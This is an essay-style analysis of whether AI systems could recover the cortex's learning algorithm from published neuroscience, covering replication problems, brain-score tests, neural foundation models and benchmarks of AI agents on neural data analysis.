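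The sceptic answered that AI needs one specific discovery, how neurons learn, and not many small improvements. Neurons don't learn by backpropagation. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, proposed a more brain-like alternative called the forward-forward algorithm, in which each layer learns to tell real examples from fake ones, but the sceptic didn't think it had led anywhere. Nor had anyone shown that a biologically detailed simulation learns from as little data as an animal does. The sceptic thinks most of neuroscience is like detailed plans for a passenger jet, which won't help engineers who can't get a simple aircraft off the ground because their metal is too weak. The complete wiring diagram of the fly brain, for example, hasn't produced any major advance in AI.

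The optimist and the sceptic are partly talking about different pieces of the algorithm. The optimist's case is strongest for the architecture, since hundreds of labs have each described a few cell types and connections, and no person can read all of it. Even there, reading may not be enough. The Transmitter credits the first large AI models of brain data to fields that had slowly agreed on shared standards, which AI can't do for them. The sceptic's case is strongest for the learning rule, because the necessary measurements may not have been made. Swanson could connect fish oil with Raynaud's syndrome only because both halves of the argument were in print, including measurements of what fish oil does to blood.

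Even a few gaps can also leave the algorithm undetermined. If an algorithm depends on 20 findings, and each has a 95% chance of being in print, the chance that all 20 are in print is only 36%, assuming the gaps are independent.

### Would somebody have found it already?

The sceptic also argued that DeepMind, Google's AI lab, already works across biology and would probably have found the answer if it were in the literature. The optimist replied that DeepMind has explored only a small part of what biology can teach AI. It employs a tiny fraction of the world's brain scientists, and even the whole field hasn't tested every reasonable idea, because people crowd into popular approaches and rework old ones.

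DeepMind's founders took the brain seriously. In *Neuroscience Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, Hassabis and colleagues (2017) argued that very few of the vast number of possible designs for human-level AI would work, so it makes sense to study the brain, the one example that does. They also observed that exchange between neuroscience and AI had become much less common as each field grew more complex. An accompanying post by DeepMind (2017) called the need for the two fields to come together more urgent than ever. Seven years later, Stachenfeld, a researcher at both DeepMind and Columbia University, told Middlebrooks (2024), in *Kim Stachenfeld on the dance between neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, that neuroscience-inspired AI was "not really super what's going on".

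Another DeepMind neuroscientist, Matt Botvinick, said in *#106*, a podcast transcript from Happy Scribe, that researchers had become better at describing which functions the brain computes, and that new tools let them watch single neurons and even parts of neurons. He saw a "yawning gap" between the two. A cortical algorithm would have to fill it by explaining how the neurons produce the functions.

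DeepMind's failure is stronger evidence that the papers don't contain enough if people there looked hard. Suppose we start with a 50% probability that the papers do contain enough. If past researchers would then have had a 90% chance of noticing, the fact that nobody has noticed lowers that probability to 9%. If they would have had only a 30% chance, it falls only to 41%. The second calculation seems closer to the truth, because AI companies mostly put their effort elsewhere and no human can read more than a small part of the literature.

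Byrnes addresses a similar objection in *Foom & Doom 1*, where he argues that a much more powerful kind of AI remains undiscovered. He concedes that very profitable technologies rarely make a sudden leap that could have happened years earlier, but he lists exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, the original Bitcoin and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. Another is causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations, which confused people for decades until Judea Pearl and others supplied a simple framework.

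The suitcase and the bat are poor comparisons because hardly anyone was looking for them, whereas researchers have, by Byrnes's own account, spent decades and billions of dollars on the cortex. His better example is the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unsolved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize and the promise of lasting fame. He didn't think this proved the solution had to be complicated, since many proofs look elegant once found.

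The strongest argument, in his view, is that the cortex does things no AI can do and so must use insights that AI researchers lack. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 essay, disputes one common reason for believing this, which is that a teenager learns to drive in about thirty hours while a self-driving system needs vastly more. The essay treats those thirty hours as a short final stage of training after roughly two decades of experience. A critic replied that the real evidence for a missing ingredient is that AGI doesn't exist yet, regardless of how people learn to drive. If the essay is right, the cortex's learning rule may be closer to known methods than the sceptic thinks, which would make it easier to find but also less valuable. Either way, the cortex proves only that an algorithm exists, and published papers may not contain enough to recover it.

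### What the proof of the Riemann hypothesis changes

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about a function that controls how the prime numbers are spread out. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Anthropic's Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. By then dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several separately written checkers had accepted it.

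Byrnes can no longer cite the hypothesis as an unsolved problem, but the proof supports his argument. A proof was possible, yet able people with every reason to look for one had missed it for over 160 years. Alpöge and Claude's approach also resembles what the optimist hopes for in neuroscience. They extended an argument that mathematicians had used on a related problem, using tools from distant parts of number theory that few people know equally well.

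Experts also misjudged how far off a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis was. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who notes that a week earlier forecasters had expected a solution in 2035. This is a reason to be less confident in neuroscientists' claims that understanding the brain will take centuries, though it doesn't show that a solution is near.

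Finding the cortical algorithm differs from proving the Riemann hypothesis because it requires measurements. A proof would follow from the definitions and axioms of mathematics, so a model could find it by thinking for long enough. But a model can't deduce how much a connection in a mouse's cortex strengthens after a reward, because that depends on how mice happened to evolve. Two different learning rules may fit every published experiment, and then no amount of reasoning from those experiments will show which one the mouse uses.

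A model can also rely on its source material more in mathematics than in neuroscience. Lean would reject the 17-million-line proof if it contained a single false step, but a false finding in a neuroscience journal looks much like a true one. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to work on "anything you can definitely test", which may not include a theory of the cortex.

The proof also doesn't yet support Byrnes's suggestion that hard problems can have simple answers, because it is seventeen million lines long, although Alpöge expects much shorter versions to follow. But if someone gave models this capable the whole neuroscience literature and years of computing time, and they still couldn't produce an algorithm that learns, that would be much stronger evidence that something is missing from the papers than the failure of human readers has been.

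### How much detail does the algorithm need?

The papers would not have to contain everything about the cortex, because a programmer can reproduce what a circuit does without understanding how it does it, as the lobster's ganglion illustrated. Byrnes's other main example in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* is an electronic circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved in 1996 by keeping the best of many random designs for a reconfigurable chip. It used only 37 logic gates, which seemed too few for its task. The circuit behaved differently on chips that were supposed to be identical, and seems to have used stray electrical effects between its parts. A physicist might need years to explain it fully, but an engineer could design an ordinary circuit that does the same task.

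Byrnes expects that evolution used neurons in the same opportunistic way, along with glia, the brain's other main type of cell. He guesses that removing the glia would ruin many of the brain's computations, but that if glia had never existed, evolution would have built circuits that do the same things without them. If he's right, a program could copy the brain's algorithm without simulating glia, even though a living brain needs them.

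Much of neuroscience works by removing or blocking something and seeing what fails. If an animal stops learning without glia, glia might do something that any learner needs, or they might just be part of how this particular brain works. It's hard to tell which from the experiment. Thousands of published reports that some molecule or cell is necessary for learning therefore don't tell a programmer which molecules and cells to include.

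The optimist in the online exchange accepted that nobody can say for certain which details are key, and expected a lot of trial and error, which computers could do in parallel. This is practical if only a few details are in doubt. Ten details that could each be included or left out give 1,024 versions to try, but thirty give over a billion. Researchers could avoid most of this work by removing one detail at a time and checking whether performance drops, but only if they already had a program that learns well.

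Byrnes replies that the most promising researchers combine neuroscience with psychology and knowledge of what useful algorithms look like. They can ask what a learner would need and look for it in the cortex, instead of treating every detail as equally likely to matter. Engineers can also fill some gaps with their own methods. For example, if the brain stores recent events in a complicated way, ordinary computer memory might do instead. This means the papers need to contain much less, but it helps least with the learning rule, because engineers haven't managed to invent a substitute for it.

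### How many published findings are true?

A study's statistical power is its chance of detecting a real effect. *Power failure* (Button et al., 2013) estimated a median power of 21% across 730 neuroscience studies covered by 49 meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies on one question. In one set of experiments comparing how male and female rodents find their way through a water maze, the average study used 22 animals but would have needed 134 for a power of 80%.

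Low power means that studies miss real effects. It also makes their positive results less trustworthy, because true positives become scarcer while false ones stay just as common. The share of positive findings that are true is

share true = (power · π) / (power · π + α · (1 − π))

where π is the share of tested hypotheses that are true, and α is the chance that a study of a false hypothesis gives a positive result anyway, conventionally 5%. Suppose that scientists test 1,000 hypotheses and that one in five is true:

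| | Power of 21% | Power of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| True hypotheses with a positive result | 42 | 160 |
| False hypotheses with a positive result | 40 | 40 |
| True hypotheses that the studies miss | 158 | 40 |
| Share of positive results that are true | 51% | 80% |

At the median power, a positive finding is about as likely to be false as true. But this depends heavily on the assumption that one in five tested hypotheses is true. With a power of 21%, 81% of positive results are true if half of the tested hypotheses are true, but only 18% are if one in twenty is. Surprising results are therefore less reliable than expected ones, which is a problem if the algorithm depends on something surprising.

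*Power-up* (Nord et al., 2017) reanalysed the same 730 studies and found that power varied greatly between areas of neuroscience. Studies linking single genes to a condition had especially low power, but many other studies had ample power. Much of the sample came from research on people, including treatment trials, so the median of 21% may be a poor guide to experiments on cortical cells. When an experimenter stimulates one neuron and sees a clear response in another, a handful of repeats may be enough. Findings about wiring are therefore probably more reliable than the formula suggests, but findings of subtle differences between groups of trained animals may not be.

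Studies with low power also tend to overstate the effects they detect. If a study has 21% power, the true effect is about 1.15 standard errors, where the standard error measures how much the estimate varies by chance. But an estimate has to reach 1.96 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level. Every significant estimate in the right direction is therefore at least 70% too large, and on average such estimates are about twice the true size. A program that took its learning speed from these studies could easily learn twice as fast as the real cortex.

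Unpublished failures make this worse. Sena and colleagues (2010) examined 525 publications on treatments for stroke in animals, and only 2% reported no significant effects. They estimated that about 14% of experiments were never published, and that allowing for these reduced the apparent benefit of treatment from 31% to 24%. The effect can be larger for a reader who cross-checks findings. Suppose two studies, each with a power of 21%, support a hypothesis that started with a one in five chance of being true. If nobody else has tested it, the chance that it is true is now 82%. If eight other labs tested it, found nothing and didn't publish, the chance is only about 50%, but the reader sees the same two papers.

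Scientists may reach different answers from the same data. *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (Botvinik-Nezer et al., 2020) reports how 70 teams tested the same nine hypotheses on brain scans of 108 people. No two teams analysed the scans in the same way. On five of the hypotheses, between 21% and 37% of the teams reported a positive result. Usually only one team analyses a dataset, so its paper would give little sign that other reasonable methods might produce the opposite answer. Analysing recordings from single neurons involves fewer steps but also needs judgement, for example when software is used to assign a spike to one of several nearby cells.

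A language model could reduce some of these problems by giving less weight to small studies, flagging famous results that have never been properly replicated, and looking for effects that shrink as samples grow. But it can't read results that nobody wrote up, and its mistakes in extracting findings would add to the errors in the papers.

### Where the measurements are thin

Even accurate and complete wiring data may not be enough to determine what a circuit does. Byrnes quotes another example from *The Idea of the Brain*, about two rival models of how cells in a frog's eye detect moving bugs, one based on work on a weevil and the other on a rabbit. Their supporters have argued for over half a century. In 2017, researchers published the wiring of a motion-detecting circuit in the fly, including which connections excite and which inhibit, but it didn't show which model was right.

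A wiring diagram also shows connections at a single moment, whereas a learning rule describes how they change. To work out the rule directly, an experimenter would need to record what a connection's sending and receiving neurons do, which chemical signals reach it, and how its strength changes over hours or weeks, all while the animal learns. This is hard because a cortical neuron has thousands of connections, each around a thousandth of a millimetre across. Neuroscientists have therefore done much of their work on learning rules in slices of brain or in cells grown in a dish, where connections are far easier to control and measure.

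Experiments on brain slices can give the wrong rule for how connections change. In one textbook rule, a connection strengthens if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weakens if it fires just after. Inglebert and colleagues (2020), in *Synaptic plasticity rules with physiological calcium levels*, pointed out that earlier experiments had bathed the slices in more calcium than a living brain contains. They tested connections in the hippocampus at more natural levels. Single pairs of spikes had no effect at the two lower concentrations and weakened the connection at a slightly higher one. The connection strengthened only when the neurons fired in bursts or at a high enough rate. Agreement between the earlier papers would have been misleading, as it is when labs all skip the same voltage correction.

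Slices can also hide part of a rule. Suppose that one theory uses Hebb's rule and another multiplies it by m, a chemical signal that varies with reward:

Δw = η · m · x · y

In a slice where m stays at 1, the two rules make identical predictions, however many experiments anyone does. Suppose that both neurons are active, so that x and y are 1, and that η is 0.1:

| Condition | m | Change under Hebb's rule | Change with the chemical signal |
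|---|---|---|---|
| Slice, with a steady signal | 1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Animal, no signal | 0 | +0.1 | 0 |
| Animal, signal reversed | −1 | +0.1 | −0.1 |

One good measurement in a learning animal could therefore be worth more than a thousand further papers on slices.

Such measurements have started to appear. *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning* (Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama, 2025) followed individual connections onto neurons in the upper layers of the motor cortex as mice learned a movement. These neurons receive signals on two sets of branches. On the branches that reach towards the brain's surface, connections tended to strengthen if they were active at the same time as their neighbours. On the branches near the cell body, connections tended to strengthen if they were active when the neuron itself fired. Stopping the neurons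 from firing reduced strengthening on the lower branches but not on the upper ones.

A single neuron therefore seems to use at least two learning rules, and a program that applied Hebb's rule to every connection would model the upper branches incorrectly. The study covers one type of cell, one region and one kind of learning, so it doesn't show whether visual cortex works the same way or what the deeper layers do.

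The sceptic in the online exchange allowed for a compromise in which AI reads all the published papers and then suggests experiments to fill the gaps. This is a more realistic way to find the learning rule than trying to derive it from the literature. The papers might narrow the possibilities to a dozen rules, and a model could work out which measurement in a living animal would best distinguish them. Researchers would then have to train mice and make that measurement.

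## How would anyone know that a proposed cortical algorithm is right?

Researchers could test a proposed cortical algorithm in ways that a wrong one would probably fail, but they couldn't prove it right as mathematicians prove a theorem. The most common test today is how well an algorithm fits neural recordings, and many wrong algorithms can pass it.

### What an exact test makes possible

Multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers, takes up much of the computing time in AI. The school method for two n-by-n grids needs n³ multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2-by-2 grids with seven multiplications instead of eight. Cutting a large grid into four smaller ones, then cutting those again, repeats the saving at every level. This lowers the exponent from log₂ 8 = 3 to log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81.

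Decades of work brought the exponent down to about 2.37. In October 2026, OpenAI published a method that reaches 2.25, and on November 24 it released an AI-generated proof that no method can do better. Andreas Maier describes the result in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026).

Anyone can check Strassen's method in a few minutes by multiplying out the algebra. The new proof about the exponent is much harder to follow, but OpenAI wrote it in Lean so that a computer could check it, as computers had checked Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis a few days earlier. The proof shows that the many researchers who expected the exponent to be 2 were wrong. A proof checker also lets an AI system discard its failed attempts without waiting for a person to read them. If a language model wrote a cortical algorithm that most neuroscientists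 found implausible, there would be no such program to show whether they were wrong, or which drafts the model should discard.

### Fit to neural recordings

The usual way to compare a model with a brain is to give both the same images or sentences. Researchers record the firing of some neurons and the activity z₁, z₂, … of the units inside the model. For each neuron, they then look for weights that make the sum

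w₁ · z₁ + w₂ · z₂ + … + wₙ · zₙ

as close as possible to its firing rate, and check the result on images or sentences that they left out of the fit. The average accuracy is sometimes called a brain score.

A model can get a good brain score for a trivial reason. Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, gives an example from her research. Language models that have only processed written text can predict activity in the auditory cortex while people listen to speech. Words with more letters tend to have more sounds, and the predictions relied on the models' information about word length. When her group disrupted that information inside a model, the model could no longer predict activity in the auditory cortex. They caught the mistake because the auditory cortex, unlike most of the cortex, is fairly well understood.

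The weighted sum can also hide differences between models. Suppose model A has two units with activities a and b, and model B has two units with activities a + b and a − b. If a neuron's firing rate is a, model A predicts it perfectly with its first unit, and model B predicts it perfectly with half the sum of its two units. No image could separate the models by this test, although the neuron resembles a unit in A and neither unit in B.

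One remedy is to limit how many units the fit can use. With only one unit allowed, model A would still explain all of the variation, but model B would explain only half if a and b vary equally and independently. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) applies this idea to recordings from visual cortex. In V1, a random model came close to one trained on labelled images only when the fit could combine hundreds of its units. A good score from a fit that can use hundreds of units is therefore weak evidence that a learning rule has taught the model anything like what the cortex learns.

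Another remedy is to choose the images more carefully. According to the Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026), hundreds of distinct models predict visual responses about equally well. The researchers had leading models design images meant to set a monkey neuron's firing to each of 11 levels, some far outside its normal range, then showed the monkeys the images. Models that had predicted responses about equally well differed in how well they controlled the neurons.

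Chosen sentences can do the same for language. Dolan (2026), in *Human brains track who did what to whom*, reports a brain-imaging study in which people and language models organised meaning differently when it depended on word order, as in "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". Most sentences have no plausible version with the subject and object swapped, so a test on ordinary text would seldom reveal this difference. The neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte discusses the general strategy of testing models where they disagree in the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026). If two models make clearly different predictions for only 2% of images, about 20 of 1,000 random images will help to choose between them. Picking the images in advance could make all 1,000 useful.

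### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

Even near-perfect prediction doesn't show that a model has found the law behind the data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with planets, because everyone knows the right answer. The force between a planet and its sun is

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

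The researchers used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million solar systems. For each one, they listed the positions of the sun and planets at intervals of either a week or six months. Then they trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next position in the list. The transformer had 109 million parameters and was trained on 20 billion tokens. Its predictions explained over 99.99% of the variation in position for solar systems that weren't in its training data.

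To find out whether it had picked up gravity along the way, they trained it a little further to output the force on each planet. They first gave it 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. Next they trained it on the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula, to describe what it was doing. They repeated the search on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, including these:

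| Source | Force proportional to |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁ · m₂ / r² |
| Transformer, second sample | cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)) |
| Transformer, fourth sample | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Transformer, fifth sample | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Doubling the distance should cut the force to a quarter, but three of the five formulas don't include distance, so doubling it would not change the force they give. For comparison, the researchers trained another predictor that received the masses, positions and velocities directly. The same formula search then recovered Newton's law from every sample, so the search program did not cause the earlier failure.

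The test was harsh in one respect, because the planets' positions may have contained little information about their masses. The force on a planet depends on its mass, but its mass has almost no effect on its path, since heavy and light objects fall at the same rate. The positions contained plenty of information about distance, though, so the lack of information about mass can't explain why distance is missing.

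Vafa and colleagues trained several types of network to predict the next move in the board game Othello, and about 90% of the networks' top predictions were legal. When the researchers further trained one network to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong, but in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged. It had learned as much about the board as it needed to predict the next move. A network trained to predict a neuron's next spike might similarly learn only what that prediction requires, which could be much less than how the circuit works.

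Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network with Newton's laws of motion built into its design recovered the law of gravity from orbital data, so the orbits did contain enough information to find it. The transformer lacked the right starting assumptions. A follow-up, *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), studies how such assumptions guide what a transformer learns about orbits. Nobody knows which assumptions to build in for the cortex.

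Program search has an advantage here because it produces equations that people can read. A physicist would immediately reject a law of gravity that left out distance. But that kind of judgment requires already knowing roughly what the answer should look like. Readable theories can also describe different mechanisms while predicting the same behaviour, as AUTO-PSYCH's three theories of coin flips did.

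### The debate over models that predict brain activity

Large investments now depend on how useful it is to predict brain activity. According to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), several teams are betting tens of millions of dollars that foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, will work as well when trained on brain recordings as they did when trained on text. Meta, Stanford University and Neuralink were among those that released or began building such models for brain data in 2026. In November, Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated in *The Journal of Neuroscience* whether models that predict brain activity will also help to explain it, and whether an explanation requires modelling the body as well.

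An April 2026 essay in The Transmitter, *Why neural foundation models work*, makes a good case for optimism. Neural foundation models can partly carry over what they learn from one animal, brain area or task to another. The essay attributes this to neurons acting in collective patterns, which are similar in different animals doing the same thing and show up whichever neurons are recorded. If brains share something like a grammar, a model that has learned it might help people write it down. Researchers have already used one such model to connect activity with anatomy. They looked at how single neurons fitted into the model's learned patterns, and could tell fairly well which area of the mouse visual system a neuron came from and distinguish up to 11 types of excitatory cell.

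That sort of link would help us work out the cortex's architecture. The Transmitter reports that another foundation model, trained on about 135,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex, also relates what neurons do to how they are connected, and can predict responses in new mice and to new kinds of stimuli. *Introducing TRIBE v2* (Meta, 2026) goes further and presents Meta's model as a "digital twin" of human neural activity that lets scientists test theories without human subjects.

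The same April essay also explains why all this might not lead to understanding. The models have so many parameters that there may be no short description of what they do. The essay compares them to the map in a Jorge Luis Borges story that was as big as the empire it depicted, and therefore useless. The models also lack a body, and the essay suggests that learning the effects of a body from recordings alone would probably take an impractical amount of data.

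Critics put more weight on these problems. Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, argue that predictive success doesn't guarantee understanding. Pavlick, a computer scientist, told The Brown Daily Herald (2026) that "you can't explain one black box with another black box". The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* uses the orbit study to make a similar argument. For over a thousand years, astronomers predicted the planets' positions by adding circles to circles. According to the essay, Newton's theory barely improved the accuracy but explained every orbit, falling apples and the tides with one law. A scoring function that measured only accuracy would have scored Newton's theory barely higher.

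Both sides can be right, because the models have different uses. Someone who wants to suppress seizures with electrical stimulation may need only good predictions. Someone looking for a cortical algorithm could run thousands of simulated experiments on a foundation model in place of the animal, but candidate algorithms would then be judged by how well they match the model, including its mistakes. Because these models mainly predict activity, they would probably help more with the architecture than with the learning rule.

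More data could improve the models without settling the disagreement. Stanford plans to collect new recordings over five years to build a digital twin of the human brain, but The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) says questions remain about whether it is feasible or useful.

### Does it learn?

The other obvious test is to run the program and see whether it learns. The full version is Byrnes's test, in which a simulation has to do everything the cortex does. An algorithm that passed would be so valuable that few people would wait for the neural recordings.

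Passing an easier version of the test wouldn't show that the brain uses the algorithm, though. Backpropagation can train networks to recognise images and write essays, whether or not brains use it. It also beat the discovered local rules at recognising digits, so a search based on accuracy alone would have selected it over them.

This matters to neuroscientists but may not matter to an AGI builder. Neuroscientists who want to know how the brain recovers from a stroke can't find out from an algorithm that learns just as well by other means. A system built on such an algorithm wouldn't strictly be brain-like AGI, but a company that wanted AGI would be unlikely to discard it.

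The builder can still use evidence from the brain to guide the search for a program that works. A program that is only partly right scores poorly on tasks, but recordings and wiring diagrams could show that its wiring, at least, is right. Once a program works, the builder can stop consulting them.

Failure on a task is also hard to interpret. A cortical algorithm can't perform a task without a reward function and substitutes for the thalamus, the basal ganglia and other structures. The system may therefore fail because the programmer wrote a bad reward function, even if the cortical algorithm is correct. Researchers could reduce this problem by first testing learning that depends less on reward. For example, they could check whether a program trained on natural scenes develops tuning curves like those in V1.

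### Getting the data into a form that can test anything

To test an algorithm against recordings from many labs, researchers must first convert the recordings to one format, which involves many scientific decisions. In *Neurodata Without Boredom*, Zhang and Branson (2026) measured how well AI agents could do this. They gave the agents the paper, data and code from each of eight studies with large recordings from mice. The agents had to convert the data so that a standard program could learn to predict the animal's behaviour, or features of its task, from its neural activity.

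Claude Code, running on Opus 4.6, and Codex, running on GPT-5.4, each tried all eight datasets three times. All 48 runs produced a file that worked, but only 5 of Claude Code's 24 runs and 6 of Codex's 24 passed every check on the result, such as whether it had the right number of neurons. For four of the datasets, no run by either agent passed every check.

Some of these failures were harmless, such as using seconds where the reference solution used minutes, so two scientists also rated 1,236 individual decisions. One of them judged 159, or 13%, to be wrong or worrying. That error rate is respectable for a single decision, but a run involved about 26 decisions. If the errors were independent, only about 3% of runs would have none.

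Most mistakes were in the science, not the programming. Agents kept the wrong neurons or trials, trusted misleading variable names, or assumed that a dataset followed a common convention when it didn't. In one run, Claude Code averaged neural activity over time steps so long that much of the detail was lost, yet the final predictions of behaviour improved. An automatic score would have rewarded this error, which would ruin a test of a learning rule that depends on which of two neurons fires first.

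Zhang and Branson also checked whether AI agents could catch such mistakes. The table compares several raters with the first scientist. The reference is a solution the researchers wrote by hand.

| Rater | Mistakes caught, of 159 | False alarms, of 1,077 good decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Second scientist | 95 | 59 |
| Claude, without reference | 45 | 87 |
| Codex, without reference | 89 | 234 |
| Claude, with reference | 114 | 219 |
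| Codex, with reference | 137 | 332 |

Without the reference answer, Claude missed over 70% of the mistakes. The second scientist missed 40%, which suggests that some of the "mistakes" were matters of opinion. With the reference answer, the agents caught more than the second scientist did, but they also flagged many good decisions that differed from it in trivial ways. There is no reference answer for a cortical algorithm.

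Newer models did better. The best combination Zhang and Branson tried, Opus 5 with an improved prompt, reached an average score of 91%, but some complete runs still contained errors. Models have continued to improve since then, and I expect agents to become reliable at this task before they become reliable at judging theories, because it is more bounded.

*A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (Horstmann, Lin and colleagues, 2026) follows a single experiment from raw video to conclusion. The experiment used optogenetics, which uses light to turn chosen neurons on or off, to find out which neurons affect how a fruit fly walks. A test of mechanism needs this type of evidence. The analysis has seven stages, from tracking each fly in the video to testing statistically whether the light changed how long its feet stayed on the ground.

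Agents based on Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 could do several stages on their own, and did especially well when they had a numerical measure of success. They were better at tracking keypoints (21 spots on each fly's body), for which they had labelled examples, than at tracking whole flies as they moved around and passed each other, for which they had none.

| | Keypoints, with a measure | Whole flies, without one |
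|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended with a worse version than their first | 0 of 11 | 4 of 8 |
| Runs that didn't submit their best version | 2 of 11 | 6 of 8 |
| Result | Most set-ups passed | No run passed |

(The first two rows count only runs that produced more than one version.) Agents working on whole flies often looked at pictures of their results, as a scientist would, but then misread them or explained the errors away. The two stages differ in difficulty as well as in having a measure, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the measure. But the agents also failed to improve steadily in other stages that had no single measure, including some that were easy enough for them to pass. An agent may therefore also fail to refine a theory of the cortex if it relies on its own judgement.

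No agent completed the whole analysis correctly. Over 12 attempts, they found only 1 of the 48 significant effects. When Horstmann and colleagues supplied correct results for every earlier stage, the agents got the final statistical test right in three of six runs, so much of the failure came from errors that accumulated in earlier stages. People make such errors too, and while preparing the tasks, the researchers found bugs in the scientists' own code that peer review had missed.

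### A workable set of tests

No single test can verify a cortical algorithm as a proof checker verifies a proof, so a candidate should have to pass several tests with different weaknesses.

| Test | What it would rule out | What could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings kept out of the search | Programs that fit only the data used to build them | A good predictor with the wrong mechanism |
| Effects of interventions | Programs that rely on coincidental correlations | A wrong mechanism that reacts in the same way to the interventions tried |
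| Sample efficiency | Learners that need far more experience than an animal | A good learner unlike the cortex |
| Simplicity | Huge networks that mostly store the data | A short theory that is wrong |

A candidate algorithm should be tested on recordings from animals and tasks that played no part in the search. *BrainWideBench*, a set of standard tests for models of neural activity, measures how well the models carry over to new animals and recording sessions. It describes evaluation as still highly fragmented, with different research groups using their own data and tasks, so it is hard to tell whether a new model is better or just had an easier test. A language model's output may also draw on the findings in a paper about a recording, even if nobody gave the model the data. The safest recordings are those that scientists make after the candidate is finished, or keep private until then.

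**Interventions.** A correct algorithm should predict what happens when an experimenter changes something. For example, a program that used Hebb's rule everywhere would predict that stopping a neuron from firing reduces strengthening on its upper branches too, which the study of motor cortex in learning mice showed to be wrong. Because this result is already published, a better test would be an experiment nobody has done, such as silencing a connection's neighbours on the upper branches and seeing whether the connection still strengthens.

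Researchers can practise on simulated circuits first. *FlyHack* (2026) uses 50 trained models of the fly's visual system, all built on the same wiring diagram, to stress-test claims about mechanism. Each simulates about 45,000 neurons of 64 types but has only 734 adjustable numbers, 604 of which set the strength of connections from one cell type to another. An experimenter can change one of these connections in every model. If a claim about what that connection does holds in only some of the models, the wiring and the task weren't enough to establish it.

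**Sample efficiency** is how much a learner achieves with a given amount of experience. If mice learn a task in about 1,000 attempts and a program needs 100,000, the program is missing something, even if it ends up performing better. The comparison is fair only if both start with similar experience, which teenage drivers and self-driving systems don't. Laboratory animals are better for this than people because researchers can control what the animals see from birth and choose tasks that are new to them.

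**Simplicity.** One way to measure simplicity is to ask how many bits it would take to send someone the data by sending a program first and then correcting its errors:

total length = length of program + length of corrections

Suppose that a short theory takes 5,000 bits to write down and leaves 700,000 bits of corrections for a certain set of recordings. A network with 10 million parameters at 8 bits each takes 80 million bits and leaves 650,000 bits of corrections. The theory is better by this measure, with a total of 705,000 bits against more than 80 million. With 10,000 times as many recordings of the same kind, the corrections grow to 7 billion bits for the theory and 6.5 billion for the network, while the theory and the network themselves stay the same length. The network's total is now smaller by about 420 million bits, which shows that the theory has missed a real regularity. So simplicity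 should count heavily when data are scarce, and less as they accumulate.

The genome also sets an upper limit on the algorithm's length. It has about three billion letters at two bits each, or 750 megabytes, and whatever the cortex starts with has to fit in that. This limit is too high to rule out much. At two bytes per parameter, three copies of the transformer that failed to find gravity would fit within it.

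Passing all four tests would be good evidence that an algorithm is right, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many candidates people have tried. If a search produces a million wrong programs and one in 1,000 passes a test by luck, 1,000 wrong programs survive. A second, equally strict and independent test would leave about one, and a third would probably leave none.

This works only for tests that the search hasn't used as its scoring function. After weeks of raising a program's score on a test, the score is much weaker evidence that the program is right. The new tuning equation was convincing because it explained the population's activity, which the search had never scored. For a cortical algorithm, it would make sense to let the search use old recordings, simple tasks and program length without limit, and to save new interventions in living animals for the end. Those interventions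 are also too slow and expensive to try on more than a few programs.

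## How much faster than human theorists could AI-assisted research go?

AI now does some of a theorist's tasks many times faster than a person can, but it won't speed up the whole search for a cortical algorithm by as much. If experiments take up 40% of the time and AI can't shorten them, the search would be only 2.5 times faster even if everything else were instant. If experiments take up 10%, the limit is 10 times faster.

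### Months of coding in days

A theorist who wants to explain part of the cortex reads the literature, forms an idea, writes it as equations, turns the equations into code, fits the code to data and checks the result. They then often have to wait for an experiment that could prove the idea wrong. Brian DePasquale, a neuroscientist at Boston University, writes in The Transmitter's *Models at the speed of thought* that agents have sped up the middle of this process. A theorist can explain a model's assumptions and data to an agent in conversation and have working code in days instead of months.

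Model fitting has sped up too. DePasquale used to spend months fitting fairly advanced models for experimental labs that couldn't do it themselves. He writes that an experimenter can now ask an agent for such a model and get it, with an explanation, within an afternoon.

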